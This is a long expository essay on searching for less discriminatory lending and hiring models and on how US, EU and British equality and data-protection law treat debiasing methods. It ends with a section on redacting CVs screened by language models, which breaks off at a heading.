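A lender that isn't allowed to use an applicant's group in its decisions can still choose which model to use. Developers can usually build many models that predict repayment equally well but approve different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Some of these models produce smaller gaps between groups than the lender's current model, and one that does so while serving the same purpose about as well is called a less discriminatory algorithm. If that model is also blind to group, the lender can narrow the gap without using anyone's group to decide on their application.

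### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) treats two models as equivalent if their performance on test data differs by less than a chosen margin. Two models with the same accuracy make the same number of mistakes on the same data, but the mistakes may affect different people. The lender's model in the running example makes 410 mistakes in 2,000 decisions. Here is how it compares with a second model that makes the same number of mistakes of each kind.

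| | First model, A | First model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 280 | 455 | 305 |
| Approved, would default | 80 | 90 | 55 | 115 |
| Total approved | 560 | 370 | 510 | 420 |

Both models approve 930 people, of whom 760 would repay and 170 would default. But the selection-rate ratio is 0.66 for the first model and 0.82 for the second, which is above the four-fifths benchmark. The second model refuses 25 more people who would repay in A and 25 fewer in B.

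Whether a lender can build the second model depends on its inputs. If the lender's scores already equal each applicant's true chance of repaying, changing decisions will generally reduce accuracy, though only slightly for applicants near the cut-off. But real models learn from limited data and fall short of the best possible accuracy, so a different model may be just as accurate.

Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists, but they do not promise a large improvement. For instance, if a model has a wide gap between groups but makes few errors, there are few errors to redistribute to narrow the gap.

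### Running a search

A careful search has five steps.

1. The lender decides what to predict, which inputs it may use and how much accuracy it can give up.
2. It trains many blind candidates, varying the inputs, the treatment of missing values, the settings and the random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of training).
3. It measures each candidate's accuracy on records kept out of training and drops those outside the margin.
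4. It adds group membership to the same records and calculates each remaining candidate's disparity.
5. It picks the candidate with the smallest disparity and tests that model again on fresh records.

Only the last two steps use group data. Neither the training software nor the finished model receives it. In reductions and adversarial debiasing, by contrast, group data influences the model throughout training. The fresh records at the end are needed because the smallest of many measured gaps is probably small partly by luck.

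Developers already compare many candidates to find the most accurate one, so Black and colleagues think that comparing disparities too would add little work. A search can also cover the choice of what to predict. They cite models trained on American tax records, where switching from predicting whether a return was fraudulent to predicting how much money an audit would recover reduced the disparity without new data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a "horizontal" search across different types of model and demonstrates it on mortgage lending.

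Critics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The lender stops when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. It cannot know that reduction exactly, but after t models it can use the upper bound

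expected reduction ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

where u is the smallest gap so far and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The part in square brackets limits the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. If the best gap is 10 percentage points and δ is 5%, one more model can be expected to remove at most 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.10 points after 1,000.

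The bound is cautious because it allows for the possibility that any better model would have no gap. A lender could show the calculation to a court as evidence that it searched long enough. However, the calculation covers only one way of generating candidates, so trying 1,000 random seeds doesn't show what changing the inputs would do.

### How much disparity a search removes

Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train.

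A real lender should expect a smaller benefit from a search than the study suggests. Each model in the study was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues note that models trained on larger datasets would probably vary less. The gap between the best and worst models also overstates the benefit, because a lender that doesn't search will usually end up with a model somewhere in between.

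Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured the improvement over an average candidate instead. They trained candidates on random resamples of the data, chose the one with the smallest gap out of 100 and tested it on new records. On the Adult dataset, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests also predicted slightly better, while logistic regression predicted slightly worse. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 applicants and already had a small gap, the search produced no reliable improvement.

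A random search can find only the models it trains. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) instead uses an optimisation program that, given enough time, can find the linear model with the smallest gap or prove that no suitable one exists. The alternative must not refuse a larger share of good borrowers than the current model does, or approve a larger share of bad ones. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would let a model refuse fewer good borrowers while approving more bad ones, even though a default costs the lender more than a refusal.

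A test on 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO compared people with short credit files to everyone else. The gap between the two groups in how often the model refused good borrowers fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, and both overall error rates fell slightly. A short file is not a protected attribute, but lenders use it in internal audits because it is linked to disparities between protected groups.

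Gillis and colleagues found a better alternative in all 18 of their audits, and the improvement held on new data in 15. Some results on the audit data look too good, however. On German Credit, one alternative refused none of the good borrowers, while the original model refused 36% of them. The audit sample had about 200 people and the model had 56 inputs, so the alternative had probably overfit to that sample.

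None of these searches guarantees a particular ratio. A lender that must meet the four-fifths benchmark may find that no candidate model meets it, whereas group-specific thresholds could reach it directly.

### What a lender can and cannot prove

A lender accused of an avoidable disparity might say that its accuracy makes the gap inevitable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that would be true. They measure a model's usefulness as TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on false approvals. If A has the higher base rate, decisions with equal approval rates and no loss of usefulness exist whenever the current model's usefulness is no higher than

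U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋) × (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and p_A and p_B are the base rates. In the running example, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.80. The lender's usefulness is 0.76 − 0.17 = 0.59, well below the limit. The limit on accuracy is 90%, and the lender's accuracy is 79.5%.

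The proof shows that a fairer set of decisions is mathematically possible. A lender may not have been able to find one, though, because the proof relies on selecting people by whether they actually repay, which a lender cannot know in advance. Laufer and colleagues say that fairer models may not be available or easy to find.

They also prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory algorithm exists is NP-complete, even for a lender that knows everything about the population, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. But with the same full information, a lender can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible disparity. If the law requires only improvements of a meaningful size, the difficulty of finding the model with the smallest disparity is a poor excuse for failing to make them.

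Judging an alternative in court is harder, because by then both sides have seen all the data and can't test the two models on unseen records, as a developer normally would. Suppose a rejected applicant proposes a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records, and approves equal shares of each group among later applicants. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, but it is useless for anyone else. A court would reject this rule, but a complex neural network can memorise data in a similar way.

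Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants. A court should ask whether it is reasonable to expect the alternative model to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Simpler models deserve more trust because they usually generalize better to new data.

Two models may look identical in development, and a lender may learn only after a year of real applications that the one it rejected has a smaller gap. When Laufer and colleagues searched among random forests on the Adult dataset, in only 30% to 37% of runs did they pick the model that had the smallest gap on new data. They therefore warn against punishing companies merely for rejecting a model that turns out to be fairer. Black and colleagues would let a court treat a rejected model as evidence, but that seems fair only if the lender could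 see the model's advantage when it chose.

### The case for a duty to search

In a disparate impact case, the person complaining usually has to propose the alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms, because applicants lack the lender's data, software and expertise, while the lender tries out alternatives anyway. They add that a lender can hardly call its model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would therefore require companies to show, as part of justifying a model, that they made a reasonable search.

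What counts as reasonable would depend on the company's resources, common practice in its industry and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, the company would need ways to obtain or infer group data, measure disparities, search for alternatives and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching.

The proposal has some support in older law. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve the same purpose with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court instead required the complainant to show that such an alternative existed, and Congress wrote that rule into Title VII in 1991. Some later courts still considered alternatives when judging an employer's defence, but given the statute's wording, the proposal is stronger as policy than as a reading of current employment law.

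When Black and colleagues wrote, CFPB officials were urging lenders to search among equally good models. The bureau's 2026 rule has since removed the liability for unequal effects that would be the basis for a duty to search in lending. States can still create such a duty, and New Jersey's disputed rule comes close to doing so for housing. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 Massachusetts settled with a student lender that had allegedly failed to test its AI models for disparate impact.

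Lenders' practice varies widely. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the non-profit Upturn and co-authors, draws on interviews with 35 people who work in fair lending. Some lenders searched thoroughly, but one often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because its staff were not sure what they would change. Many interviewees said the work could become an exercise in writing justifications for regulators.

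### How equal is equally good?

The best-documented search at a real lender ended in a disagreement about accuracy. Upstart is an online lending platform whose model uses machine learning and information about borrowers' education. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports that the firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants, then tried different inputs and settings and identified an alternative with a smaller disparity.

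The monitor would accept an alternative if its estimated performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the current model's performance. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly. Suppose the current model's measured accuracy is 79.5%, give or take a point, and the alternative's is 79.0%. The monitor would accept the alternative, but Upstart might be able to show that the half-point difference is real by testing both models on the same loans.

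Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether a difference exists, but the monitor argues that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business. A practical test is whether the lender tolerates similar drops in performance elsewhere. For example, some lenders keep using a model until its performance has fallen by 5%, and they would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer model over a smaller drop.

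Neither side persuaded the other, and the monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. It also warned that if lenders insist on exactly equal performance, they may rarely adopt a less discriminatory model. In its experience, alternatives often perform slightly worse because developers have already optimised the current model for the same measure. This tempers the claim by Black and colleagues that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could recommend the alternative, so nobody learned how the alternative would have performed on real borrowers.

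In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) questions how accuracy is measured. Models predict a measurable substitute for what people care about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police arrest the defendant again. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crimes better.

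Cofone argues that fairness must reduce accuracy only when three conditions hold: the fairness criterion does not depend on accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, and the recorded outcome is unbiased. Skin cancer detection can meet all three because biopsies diagnose the disease reliably. Forcing a model to find cancer equally often in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would then cause missed cancers or needless biopsies.

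The argument about biased outcomes is convincing, and it fits the *ABCFair* experiment, in which fairer models predicted students' actual results better than biased guesses about them. The first condition is less convincing. Cofone says that equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates, but error rates can be equal without being low. In the running example, post-processing for equalised odds reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 76.6%.

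Developers should choose the outcome to predict before they set the accuracy margin for a search. An employer that measures accuracy against biased past hiring decisions may discard its best candidate models at the third step. This risk is smaller for a lender that predicts repayment, and Cofone agrees that equalising approvals can increase defaults when a credit model uses reliable financial data.

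### Is the choice itself disparate treatment?

The chosen model passes the blindness test, but the lender chose it partly for its effect on a protected group. Black and colleagues reply that comparing models differs from deciding about people, because no applicant's result depends on that applicant's race. They add that the Supreme Court's admissions ruling concerned race in individual decisions. They accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may be legally riskier.

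*Hayden* supports such a search, since the designers of that police exam ran a similar one. *Ricci* also helps a lender or employer that compares models before using any of them. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the CFPB's new comment on proxies weigh against it, because both could apply to a neutral choice made in order to favour a group.

In the example, the lender refuses 25 more good borrowers in A under the second model than under the first. If the two models are equally accurate and the lender has used neither, those borrowers have no obvious right to the first one. Their complaint is stronger if the lender gives up accuracy to help B, because it then refuses some of them even though it had a better prediction available. A wider margin therefore makes the search more effective but harder to defend as a choice between equally good models.

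How far the search relies on proxies depends on how the candidates are produced. When they differ only by random seed, training does not reward a model for predicting group membership. Choosing the candidate with the smallest gap can still favour one that happens to use a proxy, but with 100 candidates this effect is mild. The program used by Gillis and colleagues sets the model's weights specifically to reduce the gap, so it is closer to a disparate learning process. Adversarial debiasing is also closer to one, and Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents it as the company's own way to find less discriminatory alternatives.

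A strict accuracy margin can rule out models that equalise outcomes by rewarding irrelevant traits. An employer might equalise hiring by rewarding long hair, for example, but the model would then rank some experienced applicants below less experienced ones. A search that allowed no loss of accuracy would reject that model, though one with a generous margin might accept it. The employer can avoid the problem by restricting the inputs beforehand to those with a job-related purpose.

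Testing for proxies afterwards is less reliable. Relman Colfax looked for inputs that helped Upstart's model solely or largely because they correlated with a protected attribute, and found no strong evidence of any for race, national origin, sex or age. But a complex model can combine harmless inputs in a way that reveals a person's group, and this test could not detect such combinations.

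## Which debiasing methods do European and British law permit?

A European lender has a stronger legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model than most American lenders now do. European and British law still forbid neutral practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. But they also forbid most differences in treatment based on race or sex, including those meant to close a gap between groups. Data protection law also restricts the sensitive records used for debiasing.

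### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate treatment in American law, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives a minimum height for a job as an example of indirect discrimination, because it excludes more women than men.

EU directives cover discrimination based on race or sex at work and in services such as lending. They cover discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only at work, though many member states extend this protection beyond work. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics and applies most of them in both settings.

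Suppose applicants in group B sue the lender that approves 56% of A and 37% of B. Once they show the disadvantage, the lender has to pass a proportionality test by showing that its model is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Lending to people who will repay is a legitimate aim. But if an equally accurate model would have approved 420 people in B instead of 370, the lender will struggle to show that it needed the one it used. The burden of proof is on the lender, whereas under Title VII in the United States the plaintiff has to prove that a better alternative existed. Guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which Wachter and colleagues quote, says that an aim is not legitimate if it is only to save money because discriminating is cheaper.

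Direct discrimination by race or sex generally cannot be justified as proportionate. The reasoning is that if two people differ only in a protected attribute, there is no legitimate reason to treat them differently. Narrow exceptions exist, such as jobs that genuinely require someone of a particular sex. Age is the main departure, because employers may justify direct age discrimination as proportionate. Good intentions are no defence, because British courts ask whether the person would have received the same treatment but for the protected attribute (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*).

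Finland's equality tribunal applied the ban to a credit score in 2018. A lender had refused a man credit for an online purchase, using a system that gave points for sex, first language, age and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal held that this was discrimination, even though the lender had based the points on default statistics. It threatened the lender with a fine of €100,000 if the practice continued.

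Removing the protected attribute usually prevents direct discrimination but does not guarantee it, contrary to what Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) write in *Bias Mitigation Methods*. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool let people of pension age in free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only meant to help pensioners. A model without the protected attribute would also discriminate directly if it used an equally exact proxy.

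The EU's Court of Justice has also examined the reasons behind neutral rules. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at an accessible height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A developer who builds a blind model to favour people who resemble group B therefore takes some legal risk in Europe too.

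### When an employer may favour one group

EU law allows positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantage. Its limits come mainly from cases about women in public employment. *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) applies these cases to hiring software.

In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman competed for a post as section manager in Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified, and a local law then gave the woman priority if women were under-represented. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not permit automatic and unconditional priority. It reasoned that the law aimed directly at equal representation, which should instead result from equal opportunity.

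Two years later, in *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers. It reasoned that an equally qualified woman may still have a worse chance than a man because of stereotypes. This rule had a savings clause, under which a man could be promoted instead if facts specific to him outweighed the preference for the woman. The Court required employers to assess every candidate objectively and take all such facts into account.

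*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg. Swedish rules let a university prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man unless the difference in their qualifications was too great. The Court rejected this preference and said that limiting it to a fixed number of posts would not make it lawful.

Group-specific thresholds have the same defect as the Swedish rules. If an employer sets the cut-off at 60 for men and 52 for women, a woman with 53 gets the job and a man with 59 does not. Reject-option classification treats everyone in a band of uncertain scores as equal and then decides by group. That resembles the tie-break in *Marschall*, but the band usually contains people with different scores, and no one considers whether a particular man has a better claim. Using a very narrow band and having a person review each case might be lawful,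 but it would change few decisions.

The law permits more at stages before the final hiring decision. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court let a German state reserve training places for women. It also accepted guaranteed interviews for qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, because an interview does not determine who gets the job. An employer whose classifier only draws up a shortlist could therefore add every qualified woman to it. The safest way is to hold extra interviews rather than take men off the list.

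It is harder to say whether the same limits apply to reweighing and training-time constraints. Poe and El Mestari argue that they do if the aim is demographic parity. In their view, such methods teach a model to overvalue some people's qualifications and undervalue others', so no candidate receives the objective assessment that *Marschall* requires. They compare the result to a quota and conclude that it would probably be unlawful.

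This argument is persuasive when the records are accurate and the groups really differ, as with the employer that equalised hiring by rewarding long hair, but it is much weaker when the records are biased. Reweighing makes assessments more objective at the bank whose officers favoured A. Poe and El Mestari accept that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy when the sample is unrepresentative, but they regard this as a coincidence. But for that bank, the unrepresentative records are the reason to intervene.

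The cases also concerned rules that depended on each candidate's own sex, whereas a blind model applies one formula to everyone, so they do not settle whether an employer may use sex to weight past records. They also do not settle what limits apply to other protected attributes, since the Court developed these limits in cases about sex.

### Sex in insurance prices

A 2004 EU directive required equal insurance premiums for men and women, but let member states allow different ones if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. This exception would have helped insurers who wanted to use an aware model, but the Court of Justice struck it down in *Test-Achats* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that a permanent exception contradicted the directive's aim of equal premiums.

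The ruling was about the consistency of one directive and is not a general rule about statistics, but its practical effect is broad. An insurer can't charge a man more because he is a man, even if the statistics support the higher price. The aware model that subtracted $200 from one group's predicted claims, to correct for that group's preference for red cars, would be unlawful if the groups were men and women. The same directive covers loans, so EU lenders may not use gender as an input to their models either.

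The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to use inputs that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right, such as engine size in car insurance. Engine size would pass this test because it helps predict claims among men and among women, while hair length would fail a similar test in hiring. Insurers may also keep collecting customers' sex for internal purposes such as estimating total future claims.

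The table applies these rules to race and sex in hiring and lending.

| Method | Likely position in equality law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model's results by group | Lawful | Nobody's result depends on group |
| Searching among blind models, or changing the inputs for everyone | Generally lawful, and helps to justify any remaining gap | One rule applies to everyone |
| Reweighing, relabelling or a training constraint, with a blind model, to correct biased records | Probably lawful | It makes the assessment more objective |
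| The same methods, to equalise outcomes when the records are accurate | Disputed | It may amount to preferential treatment |
| An aware model | Direct discrimination | The applicant's own group changes the result |
| Group-specific thresholds, reject option, equalised-odds post-processing, disparate impact remover | Direct discrimination, apart from narrow positive action | Same |

### Does European law favour some criteria over others?

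Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity because a perfect predictor can violate it, but Wachter and colleagues defend demographic parity for the same reason. They call a fairness criterion bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces its training labels without error always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a classifier can violate it.

In the example of the bank with biased officers, a model that copied every recorded decision would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, measured against those records. It would therefore satisfy equalised odds while repeating the officers' discrimination. A test for demographic parity would show the 20-point gap in approvals.

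Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness criteria in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, including equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. Two of the 13, including blindness, qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are bias-transforming.

They argue that the purpose of EU law is substantive equality, which means correcting for the effects of past disadvantage, whereas formal equality means treating everyone alike from now on. If a company uses a bias-preserving criterion in a field with known and unjustified inequality, a claimant can cite that inequality as evidence that the model continues it. The company then has to show that its approach was necessary. They argue that this will be difficult because a bias-transforming criterion would often have been less harmful.

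They accept bias-preserving criteria for testing, and for decisions where the recorded outcome is reliable, such as a biopsy result, and they do not claim that equalised odds is illegal. They also warn that requiring a lender to meet demographic parity could lead it to lend to people who cannot repay, and so bankrupt members of the group the requirement was meant to help.

Wachter and colleagues prefer conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants in group A have high incomes, compared with 300 of 1,000 in group B. A lender that approves 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups approves 550 people in A and 350 in B. It still satisfies the criterion because income explains the whole gap, but it must defend its use of income openly. This is an advantage over equalised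 odds, which conditions on the recorded outcome without requiring anyone to defend it. However, a lender could excuse almost any gap by choosing a convenient condition. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers might do this, and they want companies to publish the choice so that others can challenge it.

The weakest step is the claim that a bias-transforming criterion is a less harmful way to reach the same aim. This is plausible if the labels are past loan officers' decisions, but if they record repayment, a lender that moves to demographic parity approves more people who default, so it achieves its aim less well. The criterion also does not specify how the lender should meet it. Poe and El Mestari accept that a company may measure gaps between groups and drop an input that causes one, but they object to forcing the outputs to match. The two positions are compatible if a company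 uses demographic parity to find a problem and then changes the rules for everyone.

Neither position gives developers a numerical target. Waller and colleagues note that European courts have rarely relied heavily on statistics and have preferred to look at context. Sargeant and Magnusson add that British courts have deliberately avoided fixed thresholds like those in the United States. Wachter and colleagues agree that courts do not expect exact parity, and list as relevant the size of the gap, the number of people affected and the harm to each. In Europe, a selection-rate ratio above 0.8 therefore does not rule out a finding of discrimination, and a lower ratio does not prove discrimination.

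### The restriction on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which need only an ordinary legal basis. Data law therefore restricts debiasing by race much more than debiasing by sex.

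Explicit consent is one exception, but it is poorly suited to debiasing. Consent must be freely given, and job applicants may feel they can't refuse. If some do refuse, the remaining records may not represent the group. The restriction also covers ethnicity inferred from other data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data, and the same reasoning would apply to ethnicity inferred from a surname.

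According to Waller and colleagues, many organisations collect none of this data, partly because of the cost and partly because they wrongly think they are never allowed to use it to audit their systems. Without it, a lender can't reweigh its records by ethnicity or even calculate its own selection-rate ratio.

### The AI Act's exception for debiasing

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for this purpose, but only for providers (companies that develop AI systems) and only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems), and it also applies to systems that are not high-risk. The stated reason is that bias can arise from how an organisation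 uses a system, and can occur in lower-risk tools too.

A company may process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
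3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
4. No other party receives or gains access to the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

For AI outside the high-risk class, and for deployers of high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

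The National Law Review reports that data protection authorities, in a joint opinion of January 2026, urged lawmakers to give the exception a strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test for everyone.

These conditions are easier to meet with reweighing, relabelling and a search among blind models, which need sensitive data only while the developer builds and tests the system, so the developer can delete it afterwards. Group-specific thresholds need every new applicant's group for as long as the system runs. A company would struggle to argue that this is strictly necessary if a blind model could correct the bias. Using sensitive data for testing can also be harder to justify under the first condition than using it for reweighing, because anonymised records of group and decision are enough to calculate a selection-rate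 ratio, whereas reweighing needs each person's group alongside their other details.

The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits harder, and a company that has deleted the data as required may have to collect it again if it later suspects a new bias. Article 4a also does not protect anyone from a discrimination claim. It lets a lender process ethnicity data to correct a model, but equality law still determines which corrections are lawful.

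Under the European Union's amendments, Article 4a's permission to debias already applies, so that providers can prepare for the main rules on high-risk systems, which include the duty to examine training data for bias. Those rules have been delayed. They now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

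### Positive action in Britain

The Equality Act permits positive action but not positive discrimination. Employers may encourage applications from an under-represented group or offer its members training. When hiring, they may prefer someone from that group only if the candidates are equally qualified, the preference is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favouring the group. A classifier that breaks every tie in favour of women looks very much like such a policy, so this last condition may be stricter for software than for a manager who decides case by case.

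An English employment tribunal has considered a practice close to reject-option classification. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equally good, then gave priority to those from under-represented groups. In 2019 the tribunal ruled for Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man the force had turned down, because the candidates were not in fact equal. A wide band of scores that an employer treats as ties would face the same objection. Disability is different because the Equality Act gives no claim to someone treated worse for not being disabled, so an employer could set a lower cut-off for disabled applicants.

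The regulators' guidance is consistent with this. According to Waller and colleagues, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, concluded in 2020 that changing an outcome because of a protected attribute is generally unlawful unless it is positive action. The Financial Conduct Authority wants firms to choose the most proportionate way to address consumer harm in each case, rather than always apply the same fairness method.

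British data law also distinguishes between building a model and using it. For bias testing, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, points developers to a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018. This condition lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, but does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person. A lender could rely on it to compare approval rates and probably to reweigh past records, but not to apply different approval thresholds to different groups.

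Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A public body therefore can't avoid the duty by collecting no data, although the duty doesn't require it to equalise results.

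### Writing the British test as a formula

Sargeant and Magnusson translate British law into statistics. They separate real differences between people, which an organisation may be able to justify, from errors in estimating them, for which the modeller is responsible. Let ε be a person's predicted chance of the outcome minus the true chance, G the person's group and L the legitimate inputs. Their criterion, conditional estimation parity, is

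E[ε | G, L] = E[ε | L]

so that among people with the same legitimate inputs, the average error does not depend on group.

Among borrowers with three years' work experience, 72% of women and 50% of men would repay, but the blind model, which doesn't use sex, estimates a 54.4% chance for everyone. It underestimates women's repayment rate by 17.6 percentage points and overestimates men's by 4.4, so it fails the criterion. A model that uses sex would meet the criterion, but using such a model would be direct sex discrimination. To meet the criterion lawfully, a lender needs better inputs that explain the difference in repayment rates.

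A lender can't calculate the error for each applicant, because nobody observes a person's true chance of repaying. It can compare a group's average prediction with the share who repaid, which makes the criterion close to calibration within each set of similar applicants. That criterion is bias-preserving as Wachter and colleagues define the term, so the two accounts disagree about a lender with accurate scores and unequal approval rates. Sargeant and Magnusson think that forcing parity despite real differences, such as those linked to age in financial services, would harm the protected group and most likely be unlawful. Their account fits lending better, because repayment is what the lender legitimately cares about. If the labels are biased hiring decisions, small errors don't show that the classifier is fair, and the employer first has to decide whether it is predicting the right thing.

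### One shortlist under different laws

Waller and colleagues describe an employer that uses a model to choose six people for interview from ten men and ten women. The model picks four men and two women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. A debiasing method changes the selection to three of each and raises the ratio to 1. One man loses an interview and one woman gains one because of their sex. This is positive discrimination and is unlawful in Britain.

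American law would probably rule out the swap too, because Title VII bans adjusting test results by sex. The paper suggests that American law is more lenient because it sometimes permits affirmative action, but this exception is unlikely to cover the swap.

The answer changes if the groups differ in age. Suppose ten applicants are under 50 and ten are over 50, and the employer lowers the cut-off for the older group until it selects three people from each group for interview. American federal law appears to allow this. British law protects younger workers as well as older ones, so the employer would have to show that the lower cut-off was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If it could not, a younger applicant who lost an interview because of the change would have a claim under British law.

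## How can a language model be kept from using a protected attribute?

Many employers now screen applicants with language models. These models read a CV as text, so the employer has no column for sex or race to delete. A name, a pronoun or membership of a women's football club can reveal the attribute, and the model encodes such clues in its internal representation, the long list of numbers it converts the text into. The employer can remove the clues from the text, tell the model to ignore them, or edit the representation.

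### Redacting the text

Redaction is the closest equivalent to deleting a column, but it is easy to get wrong. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a deployed CV-sorting tool and found that its name detector missed names with a middle initial. After a fix, the tool removed every email address, 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers from 300 CVs. The remaining names probably did little harm, because swapping a name for one that suggested a different gender or ethnicity moved the score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. Masking affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, moved the score about twice as much.

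Removing names from CVs leaves other clues to ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised CVs for Singapore, adding languages, activities and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, and the hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. An employer can't delete all of these, because a job may require a particular language. In German CVs, grammatical gender is another clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) strips names and gendered wording from German CVs, then trains a simple classifier to recover gender and ethnicity from what is left. Any employer that relies on redaction could run the same check.

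How much redaction helps depends on which clue to the protected attribute the model uses. In a Japanese hiring experiment, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that models favoured women and that removing the name eliminated nearly all of this bias. When the name was left in, telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of the five models.

### Instructing the model

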